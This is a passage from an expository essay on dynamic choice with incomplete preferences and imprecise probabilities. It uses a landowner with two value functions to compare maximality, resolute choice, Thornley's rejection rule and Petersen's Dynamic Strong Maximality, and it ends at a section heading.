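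Maximality fails this test in the meadow example because it lets a landowner who has refused the clinic refuse the trust as well, although no plan that was acceptable at the start includes both refusals. Huntley and Troffaes show the same failure with two utility functions, in a decision tree much like the one in which the landowner waits and then sells her wet pasture late.

Huntley and Troffaes prove in their earlier paper that a rule is subtree perfect if and only if it has the properties called conditioning, intersection and mixture in the table below. Omission and addition matter for backward induction.

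| Property | What it requires | Maximality and E-admissibility | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | If two plans differ only in cases the agent has ruled out, the rule permits both or neither | satisfy | satisfies |
| Intersection | If a smaller menu keeps any permitted option, the rule permits exactly those it keeps | fail | satisfies |
| Mixture | Adding the same outcome on a separate chance branch doesn't change what the rule permits | satisfy | can fail |
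| Omission | Removing forbidden options doesn't change the status of the others | satisfy | satisfies |
| Addition | A forbidden option stays forbidden when the menu grows | satisfy | satisfies |

The entries assume that every chance event has a probability above zero. If the probabilities are imprecise, even the lowest probability of each event must be above zero. Without this condition, even expected utility can fail to be subtree perfect. An agent who is certain she will never reach some node has no reason at the start to care what she would do there, but she would care if she reached it.

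Maximality violates intersection in the example of the plots and the marsh. When all three options are available, maximality permits the large plot and the marsh. If we remove the large plot, the marsh remains, so intersection requires maximality to permit only the marsh. But maximality now permits the small plot too. Huntley and Troffaes note that a rule satisfies intersection exactly when it chooses by a complete ranking with ties allowed, so no rule based on an incomplete ranking can satisfy it.

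Backward induction places weaker requirements on the choice rule. Huntley and Troffaes prove that it selects the same plans as comparing all the plans at once if and only if the rule satisfies omission, addition, and weaker versions of conditioning and mixture. The weaker version of mixture requires only that adding a chance branch never makes a forbidden option acceptable. Maximality and E-admissibility meet all four conditions, but Γ-maximin can fail even the weaker version of mixture.

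Maximality and E-admissibility are not subtree perfect, but they keep a useful part of that property. If either rule permits a plan at the start, it also permits every later step of that plan. If the landowner uses maximality and plans to accept both projects, her rule will always permit her to continue, though it will also permit her to do other things.

The default rule lacks even this property. Applied to whole plans, it permits her to accept both projects, but once she has accepted the clinic, it forbids her to add the marsh. The theorems don't cover the default rule because they concern rules that depend only on the menu. When the options are the clinic alone and both projects, the default rule selects whichever is the default. Maximality therefore works better with planning, since an agent that uses it needs only to stick to her plan, while one that uses the default rule must also break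 her rule or find some way to stop applying it at each step.

Subtree perfectness doesn't guarantee that every combination of acceptable steps is an acceptable plan. In another example from Huntley and Troffaes, a chance event sends the agent to one of two nodes, each with two options. Under E-admissibility, both options are acceptable at each node, giving four combinations. Only two of these are acceptable as whole plans, one for each probability function in the set. The rule is subtree perfect for this tree, yet an agent who chooses node by node can still follow a different function on each branch.

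How much this matters depends on whether the agent can plan in advance in practice. Huntley and Troffaes think we should hesitate to give up subtree perfectness, partly because an agent who has it can ignore her past. Kikuti and colleagues prefer to let agents reconsider at each node, since an agent with limited resources can't compare every plan at the start. But for maximality and E-admissibility, backward induction lets the agent find the acceptable plans without listing every plan, so limited resources are a weaker reason to reconsider than they first appear.

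### When free information does harm

An agent with one value function and precise probabilities never loses by looking at free information before she chooses, because she can always ignore it and choose as she would have without it. This argument depends on her later self being willing to ignore the information.

Kikuti and colleagues rework an example by Seidenfeld in which that condition fails. In a simplified version, an agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.4 and a bet on a fair coin toss and an unrelated event E, which has a probability anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The bet pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E occurs, or if it lands tails and E doesn't. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the probability of E, so an agent who follows Γ-maximin takes it.

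If she sees the coin first, the bet depends on E alone. Its lowest expected value is 0.25 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so she takes the sure 0.4. Since she can predict this, she would pay nearly 0.1 not to see the coin. If someone offered her 0.05 to look, she would refuse and bet without looking, for an expected value of 0.5. Looking and betting anyway would have had an expected value of 0.55 under every probability in the range. Γ-maximin kept the agent from going wrong with Elga's two bets, but here it leads her to choose a dominated plan.

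The default rule has the same effect if the sure payment is the default. Before the toss, the bet is better under every probability in the range. Afterward, it is better under only some of them, so the agent keeps the 0.4.

This can happen with a value set even if all the probabilities are precise. Suppose a contractor offers to dig a hollow on the landowner's land. If the soil is clay, the hollow will hold water and attract both birds and mosquitoes. If it is gravel, the hollow will stay dry and children will play there, disturbing the birds. The two soils are equally likely, and leaving the land alone is worth 0.

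| Soil | v₁ (health) | v₂ (wildlife) |
|---|---|---|
| Clay | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Gravel | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Expected value before a test | 1 | 1 |

Without a soil test, digging is better than leaving the land alone under both functions. After a test, whatever the result, digging will be worse under one of them, so under the default rule she will leave the land alone. Refusing a free test is therefore better under both functions, and she would give up almost 1 in expected value under each to avoid it. The numbers are the bet's possible expected values after the toss in the coin example, minus the sure 0.4, multiplied by ten.

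Free information can harm her in this way only if her functions agree on a change beforehand and disagree about it after at least one possible result. If they agreed after every result, information could only help, because she would cancel the change only where it was worse under every function. The disagreement must also prevent enough good outcomes to outweigh any bad ones that the information helps her avoid. Finally, she must be unable to commit to digging before she sees the result.

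These conditions seem easy to meet. Many projects will promote one value at the expense of another, and it may be unclear in advance which value will benefit. Because the landowner doesn't know what her soil is like, her project is like a fair lottery between health and wildlife, and the test shows which would benefit while the project can still be blocked for harming the other. Information that settled what she values would not cause this problem. If she learned that v₂ was not a correct account of her values, there would be one fewer function that could block the project.

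Imprecision also affects how much an agent may pay for information. Huntley and Troffaes consider a walker who can buy a newspaper to see the weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With precise probabilities, she should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 1.2 units of utility and not if it costs more. With imprecise probabilities, under maximality, she must buy it if it costs less than 0.58, must not buy it if it costs more than 1.58, and may do either in between.

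Huntley and Troffaes also note that, with imprecise probabilities, both maximality and E-admissibility can permit an agent to pay for information that seems irrelevant. Maximality can permit this with value functions too. Suppose the landowner must choose between the clinic (10 and 0) and the restored wetland (0 and 10), and someone offers to sell her the result of a coin toss for a price of 0.1 under each function. She could buy it and choose the clinic on heads and the wetland on tails, for an expected value of 4.9 under both functions. Neither project beats this under both, so maximality permits the purchase, although she learns nothing about health or wildlife from the toss. E-admissibility forbids it, even if the set includes every weighted average of the two functions, because every weighting gives one of the projects a value of at least 5. If she has no other way to randomize, the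 purchase is more reasonable than it looks, because it gives her a compromise between her two values.

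## Committing to a plan in advance

The landowner could look at a free soil test without harm if she first decided to dig and then kept to that decision. She could also have both projects for her meadow if she decided on both when the clinic asked and still accepted the marsh when the trust asked. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends this approach, called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). On his view, what an agent should do later can depend on the plan she has already adopted. Arguments that an agent is open to exploitation usually assume *separability*, which means that only the options still ahead of her matter. McClennen questions this assumption, as *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* explains.

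According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, which Steele co-wrote, people who defend resolute choice typically also defend preferences that violate the independence axiom. The preferences that the landowner's value functions share satisfy that axiom. She is resolute instead because her ranking has gaps, which changes both what resoluteness requires of her and how easily she can defend it.

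### The default rule applied to whole plans

Accepting both projects is worth 5 under each value function, and it is the only plan for the meadow that is better than doing nothing under every function. If the landowner applies the default rule once, to whole plans, she may therefore accept both.

Planning also solves two of her other problems. Accepting both projects is better under each function than the parish council's grant, which is worth 1 under each, so she turns the grant down. If she owns the small building plot, she can plan to trade it for the marsh and then trade the marsh for the large plot, because both functions rank the large plot above the small one. If several plans beat the default and none of them beats the others, she needs another way to choose among them.

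Her wet pasture is a harder case. The only plan that both functions rank above keeping it is to toss a coin between the clinic and the restored wetland, and carrying out that plan also takes resolve. If the coin lands on the clinic, v₂ assigns keeping the pasture a value 4 higher than selling it, so under the default rule she would ignore the coin.

### A step without a shared verdict

The first problem with the meadow plan arises when the trust asks the landowner whether she will accept the marsh. Once she has the clinic, v₁ scores accepting the marsh 7.5 lower than refusing it, so to complete her plan she must accept without agreement between her value functions.

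Her first step doesn't have this problem. If she is certain she will later accept the marsh, accepting the clinic means choosing 5 and 5 over 0 and 0, which is better on both functions. If the trust asked first, the difficult step would be accepting the clinic, which would score 5 lower on v₂ than stopping with the marsh.

An agent that acts only when its value functions agree can promise that none of them ranks anything it does below doing nothing. The resolute landowner can promise this only about her plans, not about each act, which matters to anyone who has to check what she does. Suppose she manages the meadow for a village, and a villager who cares about health sees her sign the contract for the marsh. Taken alone, the contract makes things worse under v₁. To judge it fairly, the villager would need to know that the landowner accepted the clinic as part of the same plan, and that she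 adopted the plan beforehand. Without a record of this, the landowner could defend almost any act by calling it the second half of a plan.

A small change to the default rule would let her complete the plan. She could compare each option with what happens if she continues her current plan, rather than if she does nothing now, and change plans only when every function ranks the new one higher. Her first plan is to leave the meadow alone. When the clinic asks, she replaces this with the plan to accept both projects. When the trust asks, continuing that plan means accepting the marsh, which she does because refusing would be worse under v₂.

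The earlier proof about unanimous steps now applies to plans. If each new plan is better than the last under every function, the plan she finally carries out is better than her first plan under every function. But the proof no longer shows that she is better off at every point while carrying it out. Between accepting the clinic and accepting the marsh, she is worse off under v₂ than when she started.

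With this change, free information can't harm her either. If she plans to dig the hollow and a soil test then makes her functions disagree about digging, she digs anyway. She cancels only if the result makes digging worse than canceling under both functions, and then canceling is an improvement.

The plan also replaces the default as the option against which she compares new offers. Once she has planned for 5 under each value function, she will turn down a new offer worth 100 under v₁ and 4.9 under v₂, because it is worth less than the plan under v₂.

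### If the second offer never comes

So far the landowner has been certain that she will complete her plan. But the trust might run out of money, or she might fall ill before she can sign, leaving her with only the clinic. Let q be the probability that the second project follows the first. The table shows what the plan is worth for each order of the two projects.

| First project | Expected value under v₁ | Expected value under v₂ | Both functions favor the plan if |
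|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | 12.5 − 7.5q | 10q − 5 | q is above 0.5 |
| The marsh | 12.5q − 7.5 | 10 − 5q | q is above 0.6 |

If the clinic comes first, v₁ favors the plan whatever q is, because under v₁ it would be better to be interrupted after the clinic than to go on to the marsh. The clinic alone is worth −5 under v₂, so v₂ favors the plan only if the marsh is more likely than not to follow. If the marsh comes first, v₂ favors the plan whatever q is, but v₁ favors it only if the clinic has a probability above 0.6 of following. If the probability that the second step follows is 0.55, she could start with the clinic but not with the marsh.

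Suppose that, under some value function, the first step alone loses L and the completed plan gains G. That function favors the plan only if q is above L/(L + G). For the trade from the small plot to the large one, v₁ loses 3 at the first step and gains only 1 overall, so the second trade must be more than 75% likely. If the first step lost 50 and the whole plan gained 5, the second trade would have to be more than about 91% likely. A plan that passes through a very bad intermediate position for a modest gain is therefore favored only if its completion is nearly certain. Elga's agent doesn't face this difficulty, because she knows that the second bet is coming.

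q depends partly on how likely the landowner is to follow through. If the trust is 80% likely to make its offer, and she is 60% likely to accept it when it does, then q is 0.48 and the plan fails under v₂. She may also be unsure of q. If her estimates range from 0.4 to 0.9, the plan has an expected value of −1 under v₂ at the lowest estimate, so an agent that requires agreement for every combination of forecast and value function would not start it.

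A plan that both functions favor at the start can also turn out badly. If q is 0.6, the plan has expected values of 8 and 1, so both functions favor it. But there is a 40% chance that she will be left with only the clinic, which is worse under v₂ than the untouched meadow. The original default rule would never have put her in that position. She can avoid the risk if the clinic lets her sign on condition that the trust signs too, because the two offers then become a single package.

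### Offers that nobody foresees

Committing to a plan in advance doesn't help the landowner if she has never heard of the trust, because she has no plan that includes the marsh. She refuses the clinic, and by the time the trust makes its offer, it is too late for her to have both.

The landowner may still suspect that something will turn up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes people who don't realize they might be missing some possibility from people who suspect they are. Those who suspect it can take their ignorance into account, and the entry mentions a suggestion by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that they do so by induction from past surprises. If an offer that helped wildlife followed six of the last ten offers that helped health, the landowner might put q at 0.6 and accept the clinic.

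This decision would be riskier than it looks, because the figure of 0.5 assumes that the later offer would be as good as the marsh. If the offer would leave her only 1 better off under v₂ than the untouched meadow, its probability would have to be more than 83%. The entry also cites a view that an agent should always give some positive probability to possibilities she has not thought of, but a small probability would not justify accepting the clinic. The default rule's losses from surprise offers therefore mostly remain when she applies the rule to plans.

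### Intending and binding

If the landowner only intends to accept the marsh, she can still refuse it when the trust asks. A contract signed in advance that commits her to accepting it would remove that choice.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens and sail freely home, but he predicts that their song would make him stay on their island. He has his crew tie him to the mast, accepting the humiliation so that he can get home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resolute choice does not apply to him, because the song changes what he wants. The landowner's value functions don't change between the clinic's offer and the trust's, so she at least has the option of getting the result she would get by binding herself, without a sacrifice like his.

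If she doesn't trust her intentions, she can work out what a binding contract is worth to her. When she follows the default rule and looks ahead, she ends up with the untouched meadow, worth 0 under each function. With the contract she gets 5 under each, less the price. Buying it is therefore better under both functions at any price below 5, and a lawyer who knew this could charge her 4.9 under each, leaving her a gain of only 0.1.

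Gustafsson uses the same fact against resolute choice. Some defenders hold that once an agent adopts a plan, she can no longer depart from it. He finds this implausible, because people who have made plans still seem able to break them. He also argues that if adopting a plan did remove her later options, adopting it would be an extra option at the start, which a complete decision tree would have to show. That option could carry a cost high enough that she would reject it and face her original problem again.

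Binding also makes it harder to respond to bad news. Suppose that after she accepts the clinic, there is a chance d that she learns the marsh would flood it, so that having both would be worth −20 under each function. If she has bound herself, the plan has an expected value of 5 − 25d under both functions, and she should adopt it only if d is below 0.2. If she only intends to complete the plan, and will abandon it if stopping is better under both functions, she stops with the clinic alone after the bad news. The plan then has an expected value of 5 − 10d under v₂ and more under v₁, so she can accept any risk below 0.5. A contract is better than an intention only when she can't rely on herself to carry out the intention.

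### Long plans and changing values

A landowner who expects many offers has to look for good combinations among them, but she can improve on the default without finding the best plan. With twenty offers, she could examine only the 190 pairs and adopt any pair that both functions favor. However, committing early could prevent her from carrying out a better plan that she finds later.

Long plans are also less likely to be completed. If each step is 95% likely to follow the one before, a plan with fourteen such steps has less than an even chance of reaching its end. The landowner must also remember what she planned and why. If she forgets that the clinic was half of a plan, she will see only an offer that v₁ ranks below refusing. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a book chapter, argues that carrying out a commitment, as McClennen conceives it, presupposes simpler capacities for evaluation and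 memory.

Her value set might change before she finishes the plan. Suppose she accepts the clinic and then drops v₂. Her one remaining function ranks stopping 7.5 above accepting the marsh, so completing the plan would make things worse by that function. But if she would stop in that case, she has to count the change as a possible interruption from the start. If the trust is 70% likely to ask, and there is an independent 30% chance that she will have dropped v₂ by then, q is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is just low enough for v₂ to block the plan.

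Adding a function raises a different problem. Suppose that after accepting the clinic she adds v₃, which is about village traditions and ranks the marsh very low. If her current plan is her default, v₃ can't stop her by itself, because v₂ still favors the marsh. If she had added v₃ a week earlier, it could have blocked the plan. An account of value therefore has less influence if she thinks of it late, even though the timing has no bearing on whether it is correct.

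### Why keep to a plan she would not choose now

Critics of resolute choice ask why a rational agent would follow a plan that she would not choose afresh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that choosing against one's preferences to fulfill a plan "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If an agent values keeping her commitments, her preferences at the time of choice should already reflect that. The entry suggests that defenders may have in mind later "choice points" at which the agent is not really free to choose, in which case they are addressing a different question.

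McClennen defends resolute choice largely by its results. An agent who can keep to her plans gets things that an agent who reconsiders at every step can't get. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes his description of weakness of will as a "sign of imperfect rationality". Gustafsson replies that these results give the agent a good reason to adopt the plan but not to complete it. When the clinic asks, the landowner can compare 5 and 5 with the 0 and 0 she would otherwise end up with. When the trust asks, the untouched meadow is no longer available. She must now compare 5 and 5 with 12.5 and −5, and her original reason for adopting the plan, that 5 and 5 is better than 0 and 0, doesn't bear on that comparison.

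Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice seems compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it could guide action. Someone who looks at the whole tree can see that the resolute landowner does better, but the landowner has to act from one point in it. This objection is weaker for someone who writes instructions for a trustee, because she chooses from the start of the tree. She still has to make sure that the trustee will follow them.

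Machina (1989) offers another defense in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, arguing that a risk an agent has taken can still matter even if it did not come about. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favors Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although she had no such preference before the toss.

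On this view, the landowner who finds clay in her soil can still consider that it might have been gravel. She would judge digging as one result of a gamble that was fair to both health and wildlife, rather than simply as a loss under v₁. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. Once we describe the outcomes fully, nothing outside them needs to matter. The landowner could reason the same way if she cares about fairness between her values. But neither v₁ nor v₂ assigns any value to it, so she would have to revise both functions or add another.

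She might instead care about keeping to her plan for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a past decision alone gives her no reason to act on it now. The philosopher Michael Bratman is more sympathetic. He holds that people with limited time and attention need plans that they don't reconsider at every step, and he connects keeping to those plans with governing one's own life over time. If the landowner wants to govern herself in this way, she still has a reason to keep to her plan when the trust asks, although a large enough loss under v₁ could outweigh it.

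She could also change her preferences when she adopts the plan, for example by replacing v₁ and v₂ with their equally weighted average. That average ranks accepting both projects first and would lead her to accept the marsh. Gustafsson thinks changing her preferences would concede the argument, since an agent who must give up her preferences to avoid a loss seems to have had the wrong ones.

Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, recommends a middle course that he calls *wise choice*, which goes back to his *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). Like a resolute chooser, a wise chooser lets her earlier plan affect what it is rational to do later, but she also reasons backward, as a sophisticated chooser does. To predict a later choice, she uses the preferences she has now, conditional on being in the situation where she would make it. If the landowner thinks that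 adopting the plan would make her 90% likely to accept the marsh, the plan is worth 4 under v₂ and she adopts it. At 40%, it is worth −1 and she doesn't.

Wise choice therefore treats resolve as something an agent may or may not have, which seems more realistic than assuming that she will do whatever she planned. But it can't help an agent who lacks resolve. Unlike resolute choice, it also makes her choice depend on whether the offers come together or one at a time. Rabinowicz concludes that one can turn wise choice into sophisticated choice by describing the decision problem differently, but that this has drawbacks and limits.

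### Whether incomplete preferences make resoluteness easier to defend

Most of these objections concern an agent who strictly prefers to abandon her plan, but the landowner has no such preference. When the trust asks, v₁ ranks stopping higher and v₂ ranks accepting higher, so she has no overall preference for either, and maximality permits both. Accepting the marsh therefore does not go against her preferences.

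The same holds for any plan that maximality permits at the start. This is because maximality also permits every later step of the plan, as long as her value set stays the same and each node has a positive probability. If every function ranked a different course higher at some later node, every function would have ranked a plan that included that course above the original plan at the start. An agent who violates independence has no such guarantee, and may have to act against a strict preference to carry out her plan.

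Gustafsson calls a policy of this kind the Conservative Approach, under which an agent who adopts a plan follows it unless she prefers not to. He accepts that if rationality required this policy, his money-pump argument that preferences must be complete would be blocked. The policy would also stop the landowner from trading her large plot for the marsh and then the marsh for the small plot. If she gave up the large plot intending to keep the marsh, she would keep it, because her value functions don't agree on the second trade.

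But Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan that one does not prefer to follow. The landowner's only reason for not planning to end up with the small plot was that she could have kept the large one. By the time the farmer makes his offer, the large plot is gone, so she no longer has that reason. Gustafsson's objection is persuasive against the claim that she must keep the marsh. But it doesn't show that she would be wrong to keep it, and she can adopt the Conservative Approach as a policy as long as keeping the marsh is permissible. Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz, too, mainly stresses that an agent can rationally expect to follow her plans in this way, and that it is unclear whether Rabinowicz thinks it would be irrational not to.

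In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Steele examines Seidenfeld's argument that giving up ordering does less harm than giving up independence. She finds it much more persuasive than others have, though she also considers how to resist its conclusions. In her view, the critical issue is how to model an agent's future choice between branches when the agent is "indifferent" between them. The landowner faces such a choice between stopping with the clinic and adding the marsh. If she assumes she knows nothing about which she will choose, she has grounds under v₂ to refuse the clinic. If she can count on her plan to settle the choice, going ahead is better on both functions.

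The default rule makes resoluteness a little harder to defend, because it forbids her to accept the marsh once she has the clinic. If she accepts it anyway, she breaks a rule but doesn't act against a preference, and she can avoid breaking the rule by treating her current plan as the default. In either case, she has to be truly resolved to follow the plan. A landowner who adopts the plan but tosses a fair coin whenever her value functions disagree will accept the marsh only half the time. The plan is then worth exactly 0 under v₂, the same as doing nothing, so her value functions no longer both favor it.

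## Choice rules that take account of rejected options

Resolute choice helps the landowner only if she adopts a plan and sticks to it. Without a plan, she could instead remember the options she has turned down and let them limit what she may choose now.

### Never choosing worse than a rejected option

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems*. An agent following the rule never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. An agent with a value set would therefore keep a list of rejected options and never choose anything that all its functions rank below an option on the list. Otherwise it may choose whatever maximality permits.

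This rejection rule prevents the loss in which the landowner traded her large plot (5 under v₁ and 2 under v₂) for a marsh (1 and 5), and then the marsh for a small plot (4 and 1). The first trade puts the large plot on her list, and both functions rank the small plot below the large one, so she must keep the marsh. The rule works even if she didn't foresee the farmer's offer and had no intentions about the marsh when she took it. The default rule also prevents this loss, but only by making her refuse the marsh.

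The rejection rule excludes only results that are worse under every function. If the farmer offered a plot worth 5.1 under v₁ and −100 under v₂, the landowner could still take it, because it is slightly better than the large plot under v₁. Her earlier choices don't cause this problem, since maximality would let her trade the large plot for it directly.

The rule can also forbid every option she has. Suppose the council takes the marsh to build a road and offers her the small plot or a garage worth 3 and 0. Both are worse than the large plot under both functions, so the rule forbids both. She needs a further instruction for such cases, and the obvious one is to ignore the list and choose as well as she can from the remaining options.

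### What belongs on the list

In the landowner's case, the result depends on what counts as rejecting an option. Suppose she refuses the clinic and the trust then offers her the marsh. If her list of rejected options includes only explicit offers, its one entry is the clinic alone, worth 12.5 under v₁ and −5 under v₂. The untouched meadow is better than that under v₂, so she may refuse the trust too. She then has 0 under each function when she could have had 5 under each.

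To prevent this, the list must include everything her earlier choices put out of reach. By refusing the clinic, she gave up the chance to have both projects. Both functions rank the untouched meadow below having both projects, so she must accept the marsh. She ends up with −7.5 under v₁ and 10 under v₂. This result is not dominated, because v₂ ranks it first among the four plans, but v₁ ranks it last, 7.5 below the meadow she started with.

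The default rule was meant to prevent losses of this kind, so she can't simply follow both rules. Once she has refused the clinic, the default rule forbids her to accept the marsh and the rejection rule forbids her to refuse it.

Suppose she gives the rejection rule priority and follows the default rule wherever the rejection rule leaves her a choice. If the clinic asks first, she refuses because v₂ ranks the clinic lower, and must then accept the marsh. If the trust asks first, she refuses the marsh because of v₁ and must then accept the clinic. She always ends up with whichever project comes second, so the trust can secure its marsh by letting the clinic ask first. Over many such pairs of offers in random order, she would average 2.5 per pair under each function, compared with 5 if she accepted both every time. To prevent this, the list would have to carry over from one pair to the next.

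Maximality allows her more choices than the default rule does. She may accept the clinic and then either stop or add the marsh. All three undominated plans are open to her at the start.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar rule for whole decision trees and proves several theorems about it. The rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, permits a plan at a given node if it meets two conditions:

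- The plan is acceptable among those still available, by a test called Strong Maximality.
- At no earlier point was the plan strictly worse than another acceptable plan.

Strong Maximality comes from the philosopher Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who compared maximality with E-admissibility). Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete or even transitive. An agent using Strong Maximality first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one.

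The second step makes no difference to an agent with a value set. If X and Y have the same value under every function, and every function ranks Z above Y, then every function also ranks Z above X, so the first step has already ruled out X. For the landowner, Strong Maximality is therefore the same as maximality, and Petersen's rule adds only the condition about the past.

This condition gives the results described above. After she refuses the clinic, maximality permits her to accept or refuse the marsh. But refusing both projects was worse than accepting both at the start, so the condition requires her to accept the marsh.

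Petersen asks whether an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid two kinds of loss. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never takes a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this. Under maximality, the landowner can be unexploitable without being opportunistic. Petersen's main results assume that the agent knows the structure of the tree, has precise probabilities, and has finitely many plans:

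- A myopic agent that uses Strong Maximality under certainty is unexploitable. It needs no foresight, because its strict preferences can never take it in a circle.
- A naive agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality is opportunistic under certainty. It can reach every plan that was acceptable at the start and no others. The same consistency holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event never depends on what the agent plans to do after it.
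- A sophisticated agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality also reaches only acceptable plans, and the probability of an event may even depend on its later plans, as when someone has predicted what it will do.

The sophisticated agent needs a way to reason backward when it has no preference between several later options. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz, in which the agent splits the problem into versions, one for each option it might later choose, then solves each version and picks the solution it likes best. Strong Maximality alone does not guarantee that an agent using this procedure is opportunistic, but adding the condition about the past does.

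These theorems show that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated results. But they assume that the agent knows the decision tree it faces, and the landowner often doesn't.

### How much the agent foresaw

Suppose the landowner has never heard of the trust when she refuses the clinic. As far as she knows, she is choosing between the clinic and the untouched meadow. By the time the trust asks, she has lost the chance to have both projects without ever knowing she had it.

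Petersen's Global-DSM extends the rule to such cases. It forbids the agent to choose an option if she knew she could have had a better one earlier, but it ignores what she would have found on branches she didn't take. The only alternative she knew about was the clinic alone, and the untouched meadow is worse than that under at most one of her two value functions. She may therefore refuse the trust and end up with neither project.

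The rule still protects her when the farmer surprises her with the small plot, because she knew about the large plot when she gave it up. So the rule prevents losses from surprise offers if the better option was already available to her, but not if it depended on an offer she hadn't heard about yet.

Petersen argues that this has more to do with the agent's ignorance than with its incomplete preferences. Suppose the landowner owns the small plot and can trade it for the marsh, but doesn't know that she could later trade the marsh for the large plot. She may keep the small plot and regret it when she learns about the later trade. An agent that considered the small plot and the marsh equally good could make the same mistake. This comparison is fair for the plots but less fair for the meadow, where an agent with a single value function always ends up with at least one of the two projects.

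Foresight can also be a matter of degree. Both functions favor a plan to accept the clinic and then the marsh only if the marsh is more than 50% likely to follow. If the landowner thought the trust was 60% likely to ask when she refused the clinic, she must now accept the marsh. If she thought it was 40% likely, she may refuse it, although her meadow, her value functions and the offer are the same in both cases.

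### One function for a whole series

Another way to use the past is to judge a series of choices as a unit. Elga discusses a proposal he calls Sequence, under which a series of actions can be irrational even if each action is rational. Refusing either bet A or bet B may be permissible, but refusing both is not. He adapts the proposal from one by the philosopher Caspar Hare and from a principle called Caprice, which Weatherson (2008) defends in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. Weatherson concludes that all earlier attempts to extend standard decision theory to imprecise probabilities were incoherent, and offers a more modest alternative.

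Sequence needs an account of which series of choices are irrational. One simple test permits a series only if the same function in the value set supports every choice in it. The landowner may then follow v₁ throughout or v₂ throughout, but may not refuse the clinic because of v₂ and the marsh because of v₁.

This test and Dynamic Strong Maximality often give different results:

| What has happened | Dynamic Strong Maximality | One function for the whole series |
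|---|---|---|
| She gave up the large plot for the marsh, and the farmer offers the small plot | must keep the marsh | must keep the marsh |
| She refused the clinic, certain that the trust would ask | must accept the marsh | must accept the marsh |
| She refused the clinic without knowing about the trust | may accept or refuse the marsh | must accept the marsh |
| She accepted the clinic, certain that the trust would ask | may accept or refuse the marsh | must refuse the marsh |

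The one-function test doesn't depend on foresight, because it compares each choice with her value functions rather than with the plans she knew about. If she refused the clinic, only v₂ can have supported refusing, and v₂ supports accepting the marsh even if the offer is a surprise.

The test is also too strict in one important case. It forbids her to accept both projects unless she adds weighted averages of v₁ and v₂ to her set, as does E-admissibility applied to whole plans.

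### Elga's objection to narrowing

Elga considers three ways in which a past choice might constrain a later one. In the most direct, which he calls Narrow, acting changes the agent's opinion. On this proposal, an agent who refuses bet A narrows her range of probabilities for H from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8, the part that supports refusing. She is then inclined to accept bet B. If a set of probability functions represents her opinion, acting removes the functions that do not support what she did.

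Elga objects that this makes her change her opinion without new evidence. Suppose her probability of rain is imprecise enough that she may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket. Under Narrow, putting on the poncho makes her confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket makes her confident that it won't. But she has learned only what she is wearing, which neither affects the weather nor indicates what it will be.

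Narrowing would remove v₁ from the landowner's value set when she refuses the clinic. She would then accept the marsh, because it scores 10 higher than the untouched meadow on v₂. Whether Elga's objection applies depends on why she has a value set. If she is unsure which account of her values is correct, refusing a clinic gives her no evidence about this, much as the poncho gives her no evidence about rain. But if Horne is right that a person may choose which ideal self to follow, she can drop v₁ without evidence by siding with v₂.

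Even then, narrowing seems excessive, because it would change her decisions about land that has nothing to do with the meadow. After refusing one clinic, she would restore the wetland on her wet pasture because only wildlife would be left in her value set.

### The same prospects with a different past

Elga makes a different objection to Sequence and to a proposal called Plan. Under Plan, whenever an agent with imprecise probabilities acts, she forms a plan to make her later actions fit that action, and she follows the plan unless something unforeseen happens. For example, if she refuses bet A, she plans to accept bet B.

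Elga asks us to imagine Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise opinion about rain. In one situation she has refused bet A and now considers bet B. In the other, nobody has offered her A. Her opinion about rain is the same in both, and so are the monetary consequences of accepting or refusing B. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one situation but not in the other. Plan, Sequence and Dynamic Strong Maximality all imply that it does require this.

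The same objection applies to two landowners with identical meadows and identical value sets. One refused a clinic last week and the other never heard from one. Both now have an offer from the trust. Accepting is worth −7.5 and 10, and refusing is worth 0 and 0. Under Petersen's rule, the first may have to accept while the second is free to refuse. The probability example above makes this look even stranger, because two owners who both refused a clinic may face different requirements if one had thought the trust 60% likely to ask and the other 40%.

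A defender might answer that the first owner would be breaking a plan or policy. Elga asks whether she minds breaking it. If she does, for example because it makes her feel guilty, the two owners' situations differ in something she cares about, so the case has changed. If she doesn't, he finds it mysterious why breaking the plan should count against refusing, and he compares a bare rule against breaking plans to one against breaking mirrors.

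### Replies to the objection

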